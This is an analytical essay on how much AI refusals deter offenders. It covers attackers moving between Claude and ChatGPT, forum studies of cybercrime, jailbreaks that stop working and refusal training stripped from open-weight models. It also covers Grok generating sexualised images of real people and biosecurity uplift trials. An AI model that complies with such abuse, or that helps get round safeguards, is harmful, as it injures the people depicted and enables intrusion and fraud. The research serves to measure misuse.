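Switching from Claude to ChatGPT may not have helped the attacker much. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that the attacker went to ChatGPT for help with moving through networks and avoiding detection, and that OpenAI said its tools refused to comply.

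Most of the attacker's use of OpenAI's models doesn't appear to have been a reaction to refusals. The security company SOCRadar says that each model supported a separate part of the operation. Barrientos reports in *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* that Claude carried out 75% of the attack commands, while GPT-4.1 automatically produced 2,597 intelligence reports. The attacker must have set up the automated reporting deliberately, because turning to a second chatbot whenever the first one refused would not produce thousands of automatic reports.

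OpenAI's statement is consistent with these figures if its models refused questions about the intrusion but processed the stolen information. The attacker most likely used both models throughout and switched between them at least once because of a refusal. The refusals during concealment and execution did not stop the theft, which ThaiCERT says exposed about 195 million records.

### Offenders who leave no trace

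These cases probably make refused offenders look more persistent than they are. Someone who keeps trying after a refusal leaves a longer record for the provider to describe than someone who gives up. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

Suppose a model refuses 100 offenders. Fifty give up, 40 go elsewhere, and ten keep trying with the same model. The provider sees only that ten persist and 90 stop using it. It would see the same thing if ten had given up and 80 had gone elsewhere, but the refusals would then have stopped a tenth of the offenders instead of half.

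The account of the user who planned the Takaichi campaign was inactive for about two weeks, and anyone checking it then could reasonably have recorded the campaign as blocked. OpenAI learned otherwise only because the user came back for help with an office document, which most offenders have no need to do.

The companies' accounts have other weaknesses. A company has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and only it can see the full conversations. Much of the evidence about results comes from the offenders. An official writing a status report for superiors and a scammer reporting the day's takings both have reason to exaggerate.

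Companies that share information can find some of the offenders who move between providers. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its service after an earlier disruption led Anthropic to an account producing political propaganda in Kenya. But when an offender switches to an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a record of what they do with it.

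## Which steps can offenders get from search, forums or ready-made tools?

Providers can't see what offenders do after they leave a service, but many offenders talk to one another on underground forums, and researchers have collected these conversations for years. The conversations show what offenders relied on before AI models existed, and therefore what they can go back to when a model refuses.

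### Crime sold as a service

In the 1990s, newcomers to hacking usually began with tools that someone more skilled had written. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how this grew into a service industry. The tools were hard to use, so a second trade developed to help customers run them. Sellers eventually found they could make more money by running the tools themselves and charging for access and support. One group may now specialise in breaking into networks, while another rents out infected machines. Most offenders also reuse programs, website templates and instructions that circulate online, so they can commit a technical crime without much technical skill.

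Offenders can also buy services that disguise malware so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it. Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) studied these services in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, analysing 491 threads posted on one forum between January 2020 and August 2025. Customers valued regular updates, because a disguise stops working once antivirus companies learn to spot it, and some sellers updated theirs daily. Customers also wanted a supplier they could trust. Services ranged from cheap automated orders to more expensive custom development, and some buyers hired a developer on a salary.

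A single answer from a model is a poor replacement for a service like that. A model that can repeat the work automatically, as AI agents did for the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report, is a better replacement. If a model refused, such a group could probably buy the disguise instead, so it would have to spend money and lose some time.

### What a model adds for a beginner

Hughes and colleagues studied how far AI had changed this trade. They searched a database of more than 100 million posts for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. After software sorted the threads by topic, two researchers analysed about 3,200 closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

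They chose 300 of the 3,200 at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that an AI model had picked out as being about programming with AI. The model's selection was misleading because it was full of long, detailed conversations about AI programming, which were rare on the forums as a whole, and it missed other uses of AI that were much more common.

Beginners got little help from models. They often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or how to ask for a fix, and ready-made programs were easy to find, sometimes free, and took less work. Refusing to help a beginner with such a step therefore deprives them of almost nothing.

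Skilled users benefited too, mostly on ordinary programming. With models, they no longer had to look up error messages or copy code from reference sites. One forum member spent an hour trying ten programs he found online, but none handled his email quite as he wanted. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. This is only an anecdote, but it compares search and a model on the same task, which the AI Security Institute's fraud study did not do.

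Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or to make remote-control malware harder to detect. They argue that if models were producing real gains, forum members would be selling the results or showing off their methods. This is a good argument about beginners, who have to ask for help somewhere, but a weaker one about skilled offenders, who have good reason to keep a profitable method quiet. The study covers only forums that are open to anyone, so it also leaves out closed groups and state spies, who feature heavily in the companies' reports.

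The version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* accepted for a workshop in June 2026 concluded that offenders were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for cybercrime-specific programming. An update with data up to mid-2026 reports that AI programming has spread widely on the forums since January, but still produces good results only for people who already have skills. Newcomers complain that their projects become impossible to maintain. Others finish and announce a program, then find they can't make money from it. Most of the work is generic code that any business might need, so refusals barely affect it.

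### Teachers and hired hands

A model that answers every question about hacking could, in principle, replace forums as a place to learn. Hughes and colleagues think people have exaggerated this risk, because newcomers value the company and sense of belonging as much as the information. Forum members were annoyed when others posted chatbot-written text, and one said he came to the forum for human interaction.

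This fits Hutchings and Pastrana's script of paid sexual chats under a false identity, in which offenders prepared by learning the method from other members. If a model refuses to teach a newcomer, that person can still find teachers, suppliers and accomplices on a forum. The refusal might do some harm if it sends a curious person there, although neither study examined this.

However, the forums may be becoming less useful for learning. Members reported falling traffic and an ageing membership, and several forums were struggling with large numbers of low-quality AI posts. If offenders can learn less from forums, a model's refusal to teach them will matter more.

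Hired programmers, by contrast, may be getting cheaper. Since January 2026, forum members have reported falling prices for software work and a shortage of freelance jobs. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that the security company Sophos found similar fears in its own reading of the forums. Hughes and colleagues worry that layoffs will push skilled developers into crime. If so, an offender refused by a model could hire a person for less than before.

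### Chatbots sold to criminals

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots that supposedly answer any criminal request. These got a lot of news coverage but much less practical use. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future or complained that the code didn't work. After one well-known product closed, its apparent developers admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on a freely available model. Discussion of such products has declined since early 2024.

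Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached similar conclusions from different data in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They used a security company's AI search tool to collect 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 and kept 163 of them, from 21 forums. Some of these forums admit members only by invitation or after vetting, so the study covers people whom Hughes and colleagues could not observe. Dupont and colleagues rated about 32% of the conversations as technically expert and 40% as basic.

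Fifty of the threads mentioned a total of 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or repackaged ordinary models. Buyers also worried that a seller might steal their data or that the service was a trap. These worries are a drawback of switching from a mainstream model to a criminal one, because the user has to trust a criminal with their plans.

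Dupont and colleagues concluded that offenders' use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage" in early 2025. Like Hughes and colleagues, they saw more promise for AI in fraud than in writing malware. An AI tool made the first selection for their sample and may have missed uses that nobody thought to ask for, a weakness the other study exposed. Some of the posters may also have been undercover security analysts.

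New products still keep appearing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that Sophos found a subscription service that could generate malware. In December, the Russian technology news site CNews reported in *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) that sellers were passing off ordinary models to novices as hacking software, with subscriptions typically costing $20 to $50.

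These reports show that somebody expects to find customers, but not that the customers commit more crime or that the malware is better than what they could already get ready-made.

### Did safeguards keep the models unhelpful?

Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards have an effect even though people can get round them. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways past the mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to models they could run themselves, but these were slower, less capable and demanding on hardware. The researchers think these difficulties have kept offenders from building large operations on the mainstream models.

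Hughes and colleagues also point to people who charge for making fake nude images of real women. If any model would make these images on request, there would be little to sell, so the trade suggests that safeguards stop at least some untrained users. But one seller was asking only $1 a picture in 2023, so people who couldn't get round the safeguards themselves could still buy an image for very little. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. This seems promising, because a rising price would be much better evidence than a rising number of refusals.

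Forum complaints about chatbot safeguards show that offenders are losing time, but not how many crimes they abandon. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in the University of Edinburgh's public summary, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, that safeguards on the major chatbots are "having significant effects in reducing harm".

The finding that models add little for beginners doesn't show that refusals are unnecessary. The forum members were mostly using either capable models with safeguards or weaker models without them, so their experience doesn't show what a beginner could do with a capable model that refused nothing. Refusals may even have caused some of the disappointment on the forums.

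### Spam, bots and romance

The offenders who gained most from AI were already working in bulk. Some fill websites with text, push the sites up the search rankings and earn money from advertisements. They used to rely on templates and recycled articles, and now they use models to write the articles. Others run many fake social media accounts and use AI to make the accounts behave less predictably, so that they are harder for platforms to detect. Romance scammers and sellers of fake sexual chats use models to talk to more people, or to make a few conversations more convincing with generated pictures and cloned voices.

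All of this needs people to manage it. People who generate articles still edit them so that search engines don't rank them lower, and those who automate accounts introduce the automation slowly so that platforms don't ban them. Much of the skill is in this kind of management, which members learn from one another.

Widespread use of AI also reduces offenders' profits. Search spammers complained that people now ask chatbots instead of visiting websites, and that Google's AI summaries take away more of their readers. Some romance scammers said that potential victims were turning to chatbots for companionship, and that those who remained had become more suspicious. A few members therefore recommended returning to human conversation and charging more for it.

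### More reports of abuse after ChatGPT

Forum posts show what offenders talk about, but even a small change in how they work could produce a lot more crime. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) looked for an increase in two public databases of complaints. One contained 464 million reports of internet addresses involved in suspicious activity from January 2022 to October 2023. The other contained 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from January 2021 to October 2023.

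They fitted the following equation to the weekly counts:

reports in week t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂(1 after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0) + β₃(weeks since release) + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the release on 30 November 2022, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards.

| | Suspicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before release, per week | +14,110 | +4.2 |
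| Jump at release | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in trend, per week | −16,670 | +10.2 |

Both jumps are too large to plausibly be chance. The change in trend for suspicious addresses could be chance. If the estimate is accurate, the excess over the old trend had shrunk to less than a third of the original jump by the end of the data. For cryptocurrency scams, the jump remained after adjusting for the price of Bitcoin, but the continuing rise afterwards was no longer distinguishable from chance.

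A study like this can show that reports rose around a certain date, but not why. Luu and Samuel advise caution about causation. They note that comparing the reports with a series that AI should not have affected would help rule out other causes, but they didn't include one. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released, which could have led more people to report scams. The number of reports also depends on how many people and automated systems are reporting. It would also be surprising if enough offenders had rebuilt their operations around a brand-new chatbot to cause an immediate jump of about a quarter in reports of suspicious addresses.

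The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the forum studies. A few people sending spam or running bots could generate many more reports while beginners still struggled to write malware, and search spam was one of the first uses of ChatGPT that forum members discussed. But the time series can't show that this happened, because it doesn't record who used AI or for which step. It also ends a year before forum members began to complain that safeguards were becoming harder to get round, so it provides little evidence about today's refusals.

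### Sorting the steps

The forum evidence supports roughly grouping the steps by the best alternative offenders have to using a model. A step can move between groups as prices and models change.

| Best substitute | Typical steps | Stages | What a refusal costs the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bought service | Getting into a network, renting infected machines, disguising malware | Preparation, execution, concealment | A fee, and the risk of a dishonest seller |
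| Other people | Learning a scheme, choosing suppliers, keeping fake accounts from being banned | Preparation, concealment | Little, since many newcomers prefer people anyway |
| Search | Finding ready-made programs, fixing common errors, looking up known flaws | Preparation | Minutes or hours, usually once |
| Nothing as cheap | Holding many fluent conversations at once, writing endless varied text, producing custom code quickly | Preparation, execution | Wages or the offender's own time, again and again |

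Search is not always a good substitute for a model, even when the material is public. In the *PentestEval* tests of staged intrusions, searching a library of known exploits worked far less often than asking one of the older models. Biologists have compared models with web search in controlled trials. Similar trials for fraud and intrusion would make the third row much less speculative.

The last row includes the work that scam centres hire people to do. Answering each victim promptly and believably is the expensive part, because without automation it takes one person for every few conversations. Reconnaissance probably belongs in that row too when an offender wants to research thousands of small targets, as in the email fraud that Cisco Talos described, but the forum studies barely cover it.

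## Which steps can offenders get from another model?

Another model is usually the closest substitute for one that refuses, because it can do the same work about as fast. Each provider sets its own rules and can enforce them only on its own service. If an offender can choose among n models, and cⱼ is the cost of doing a step with model j, the cost after a refusal is

s = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

counting only the models that will do the step well enough. A company that tightens its rules raises s only if its own model was the cheapest of these.

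The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters in January 2026. X, the social network, had just promised to stop its chatbot, Grok, from posting sexualised pictures of real people. The reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in the middle of the month and in 29 of 43 at the end. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, but their refusals would have done little to stop anyone who knew about Grok.

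Llama's refusals are the least binding of the three because it is an open-weight model, so people can alter their own copies. One of the uncensored models in the AI Security Institute's fraud study was an altered Llama.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company can tighten the rules of a closed model at any time, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An offender with the right equipment can still use the best open-weight model for any step it can do, even if closed models refuse.

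Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. On this index, Epoch AI found, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by a similar number of points. For computer security there are two recent estimates, one from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, and one from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

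| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Computer security | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 |

AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as the best closed models of four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

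Neither figure shows when open-weight models will catch up with the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

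Z.ai reported better results for its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai had trained the model on security tasks, so one good score is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's broader index, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. If Epoch AI counted back from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, before the April jump.

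### What six months of refusals can do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model can do a step in 5 hours, the best alternative takes 200, and an offender is willing to spend at most 20. Every closed provider refuses the step from the first day. Six months later, an open-weight model can do it in 8 hours. The refusals block the offender for six months and after that add 3 hours to the step. Offenders who are willing to wait are only delayed, by three months on average if they turn up evenly over the six months.

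Closed models keep gaining abilities, so there is always something for refusals to block. But refusals block only the abilities gained in the last few months, and only where search, forums or hired help can't substitute for them.

The value of a temporary block depends on what defenders do with the time. If they find and fix a software flaw during those months, an open-weight model that could have found it will be released too late to help offenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this reason. Defenders have no comparable fix for fraud. Open-weight models can already write messages, translate and chat, so refusals stopped blocking most of the work in a scam long ago.

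Offenders can also use another model for some of the work in an intrusion. Developers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to write working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 per exploit. If a closed provider refuses this step, a capable group can switch to GLM-5.3, which adds at most that amount per exploit and the work of setting up the model. Firefox's developers could disrupt this step more than a refusal does by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

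### Who can run one?

Switching to an open-weight model may save money. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also made less progress in the attack, so comparing prices per run overstates the savings. But on tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

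Those are prices for using the models through a company's service. Using a service requires no special hardware, but the company can watch the requests, refuse some and ban the customer. Offenders who run the model on their own machines avoid all three, so the substitute can carry less risk of detection than the model that refused.

The hardware is harder to get. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, still has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A software developer who blogs as jyn thinks almost anyone with some savings could run it day and night. That is one person's opinion, and many casual offenders don't have the savings. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone with an ordinary gaming computer may therefore have to wait longer for a comparable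 model than a well-equipped group, which waits four to seven months.

People without the skill or equipment can ask someone who has both. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request fake sexual images of real people. Those asking generally can't make the images themselves, so a small group of regulars makes them, mostly with open-weight models. One regular produced 780 items during the 41-day study. An image model needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a video model about 24, which Cui and colleagues say is beyond many users.

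*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between forums. Technically skilled users gathered on 4chan, while people on Reddit mostly promoted ready-made commercial apps, 54 of them in under six months. Forum members who teach others were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. A beginner therefore often gets the next-best model through a person or a business, and has to wait, pay a fee or reveal the request to a stranger.

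### What Grok added

Fake sexual images are a good test of how much convenience matters, because unrestricted tools for making them existed long before Grok offered one. During the Grok episode, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, wrote that dedicated services already "make millions and reach millions".

In December 2025, xAI, which makes Grok, began letting users alter a picture by asking Grok's public account on X. On 31 December the company's head, Elon Musk, shared images that Grok had made, including one of himself in a bikini. In a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 from the nine days before.

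The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a broader definition and estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000. The sample contained 101 images of children, so chance alone could shift the estimate of 23,000 by about a fifth in either direction.

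These totals somewhat overstate the number of victims. Indicator noticed that adult performers were asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures to attract attention, and many people appeared in more than one image. Even so, the volume was far higher than researchers had recorded anywhere else. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the 4chan board in 41 days, or about 590 a day. Grok's public account posted roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, more than 300 times as many. The 4chan material was generally more explicit, so this is a comparison of volume, not harm.

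*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok reduced the work of making and sharing fake sexual images. Offenders previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, the tool was part of the site, the photograph was often there already, and Grok posted the result in public. Grok was also free, unlike most services of this kind, according to TechSpot. Offenders save this effort on every image, much as fraudsters who automate research save effort on every victim.

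Convenience can't explain the whole surge, though. The account was producing about 35,000 images a day before Musk's posts, so the feature was already public and easy to use. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics examined about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Later estimates for the peak are broadly similar, at 41% and 65%. Musk's posts seem to have brought in many more users, who used Grok for much the same things as earlier users did.

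### After the restrictions

On 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. The total number of images had also dropped considerably, so the number showing people in minimal clothing must have fallen by even more than the share did. The timing suggests that the fee, or unannounced safeguards, caused much of the drop before the formal ban.

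Grok continued to make intimate images of real people throughout the five weeks from 19 February to 27 March. Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok from this period and could examine 50,041 in which it had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had provided it. In 57 cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. "Intimate image" is a much narrower category than "minimal clothing", so the 53%, 10% and 3% figures don't form a single trend.

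X's restrictions covered Grok's public account but not its app or website. AI Forensics and the magazine *Wired* found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than the public account did. Reuters also ran its test after the restrictions began. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes dozens of such images and videos that *Wired* later found through public links. Grok keeps new creations private by default, so nobody outside the company knows how many users moved from the public account to the app. The restrictions certainly reduced how much of this material strangers saw on X, but it is unknown whether people made less of it.

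### Casual users and determined ones

One reading of the episode is that people make far more of these images when doing so is convenient. Tools for making them had been available for years, but hundreds of thousands a day appeared only when a free tool became famous on a large social network, and the numbers fell within days of a fee being introduced. On this reading, most of the people involved would never have looked for a specialised service, so a refusal by the model at hand would come close to stopping them.

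The other reading is that determined offenders go elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened in spring 2025, when the US Congress passed a law against publishing such images and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, closed a week later. They followed three other sites and compared each section for fake images with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site:

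effect in week t = Yₜ − Σ wⱼXⱼₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of posts in the section for fake images, Xⱼₜ is the number in another section j, and the weights wⱼ make the weighted mix of other sections match the fake-image section as closely as possible before the law passed. After it passed, 4chan's request board received about 3,300 more posts a week than the mix predicted. A second site received 737 more, and the AI section of a third site received about 103 more.

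This is good evidence that the closure didn't reduce activity on the remaining sites, but weaker evidence that it sent people there. The rise on the second site began before the law passed, and 4chan had been offline for much of April. Image and video models were also improving at the time, which could have made the AI sections outgrow the others even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

The two readings are compatible if they describe different people. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases from 839 users. Of those users, 170 had more than one case and accounted for 56% of the total, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of all cases. The other 669 users had one case each, although the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations and probably missed some repeat requests. Both committed and occasional users therefore remained after the restrictions, and a further refusal would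 probably stop more of the occasional users.

Convenience probably has a smaller effect on fraud. Many of Grok's users seem to have joined a craze and had little reason to spend an evening on it, while a fraudster expects to make money from that time. Refusals could still reduce the number of people who drift into fraud out of curiosity, but a scam centre that already pays for staff and advertising can also pay for another model.

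### Can safeguards in open-weight models last?

Refusal training is the main safeguard left once a model's weights are public, and AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this didn't stop the testers from completing their evaluation.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data doesn't reliably provide lasting protection either. Cui and colleagues note that the developers of the most widely used video model on the 4chan board said they had filtered out inappropriate content, but other people later trained copies of it to produce sexual videos. Altered models can also remain available after a hosting site deletes them. Almost all the altered models for sexual images that forum members shared came from two large hosting sites. Those sites had deleted 63% of them at least once, but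 all were still available elsewhere.

Z.ai instead delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, giving selected security partners two weeks to evaluate the model first. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six or seven months, but defenders can fix some flaws in that time, and nobody can undo the delay afterwards, as they can with refusal training.

Refusals by closed models now serve little purpose for steps that open-weight models can already do. Some commentators go further and conclude that these refusals no longer serve any purpose. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June, and ORF Middle East, a think tank, says that restrictions "relocated the frontier rather than curtailing attacks". The argument was premature for the newest abilities, since CAISI found June's best open-weight model well below the strongest closed ones.

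The case is stronger for safeguards on the services around an open-weight model. Many people use such a model through a hosting company because they lack the hardware, and the company can filter requests as a closed provider would. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, has a policy on depicting real people that Medeiros and colleagues consider proof that hosts can act effectively. Offenders can move to a less careful host, as the surviving copies of deleted models show. But such a policy is a bigger obstacle for beginners who depend on a familiar site, a simple app or a helpful stranger than for the few who can run everything themselves.

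Openly released models also help defenders, including those whom closed models refuse to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, replies that attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its methods within a week, as a ransomware group can.

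## What do refusals stop when the harm needs physical action?

A model can write a scam message, but it can't handle laboratory equipment or transport a weapon, so a refusal can affect the physical stages of a harm only by withholding advice. In biological misuse, most of the physical work comes in preparation, while in a planned attack the execution is physical too.

Refusing to give people information prevents little if most people would fail at the physical stages anyway. But if good advice gets people through those stages, it may be the most valuable help a model can give, and refusing it could block the crime. Biologists have tested this in controlled trials comparing people who have a model with people who have only web search. For violence, the evidence is limited to chatbot tests and a few documented cases.

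### Plans on paper

The first trials, published in 2024, ended with a written answer or plan. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two of them. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most mildly compared with internet access. RAND had teams plan biological attacks with or without a model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that RAND's trial had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. A trial that small could easily have missed a modest effect, and those models are long out of date.

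Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial with a newer, unreleased model. They asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used web search, another used the model, and a third planned with search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

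The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. For biological weapons, no measure improved materially, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the plans made with it. This instruction evidently didn't make a novice's plan much better than one made with a search engine. The standard was demanding, though, so smaller gains could have gone uncounted.

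Only one of the other three classes of weapon met the standard. After the developers gave the model further safety training and updated its filters, that class no longer met it in a repeat test. This is fairly direct evidence that safeguards can limit users to roughly what they could plan with search, though nobody carried out any of the plans.

Models help novices much more with biology tasks that they can finish on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%, though they still got most answers wrong. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

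### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to practical work. The trial included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled a workflow with both medical and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models as well as the web, and 76 to use the web without AI.

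| Outcome | Models and web | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed one routine procedure | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The routine procedure showed the clearest difference between people with and without models. The difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. No other task showed a significant difference. Participants could get good step-by-step instructions for the routine procedure, but they struggled with a task that combined computer analysis and laboratory work because the models often gave wrong answers.

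The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial indicates roughly how much help novices would have lost if those models had refused everything. The best estimate is that novices would have lost no help with completing the core tasks, but this is very uncertain because only nine people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to finish without models and about 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

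Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach it better than reading about it. If a model refuses to help an offender learn this kind of skill, YouTube is still a good substitute.

### A chain of difficult steps

People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, yet they were no more likely to complete the core tasks. An invented example shows how this can happen. If a workflow has three stages with chances of success p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the stages are independent, the chance of finishing is

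P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of completing each of the first two stages and a 10% chance of completing the third. The chance of finishing all three is 3.6%. If a model raises the first two chances to 75% but doesn't help with the third, the chance of finishing becomes 5.6%. In a group of 77, about four people would finish instead of three, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. If nobody could do the third stage, help with the first two would not change how many people finish.

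Refusing help with the first two stages would then prevent about a third of the successes. That reduction might not justify much inconvenience to legitimate users if the harm were a small fraud, but it would matter a lot for a weapon that could kill thousands. A trial that finds no significant difference in completion can't rule out a reduction of this size.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect of 1.42 would help novices somewhat, but it wouldn't make most of them competent laboratory workers.

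A real offender would also face stages that the trial left out. The researchers provided the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double given such a result, presumably because they expected other obstacles to stop many of the people who had mastered the laboratory work.

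### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on one explanation for the trial's result, which is that models can't teach tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that people gain by doing something). They and other researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models.

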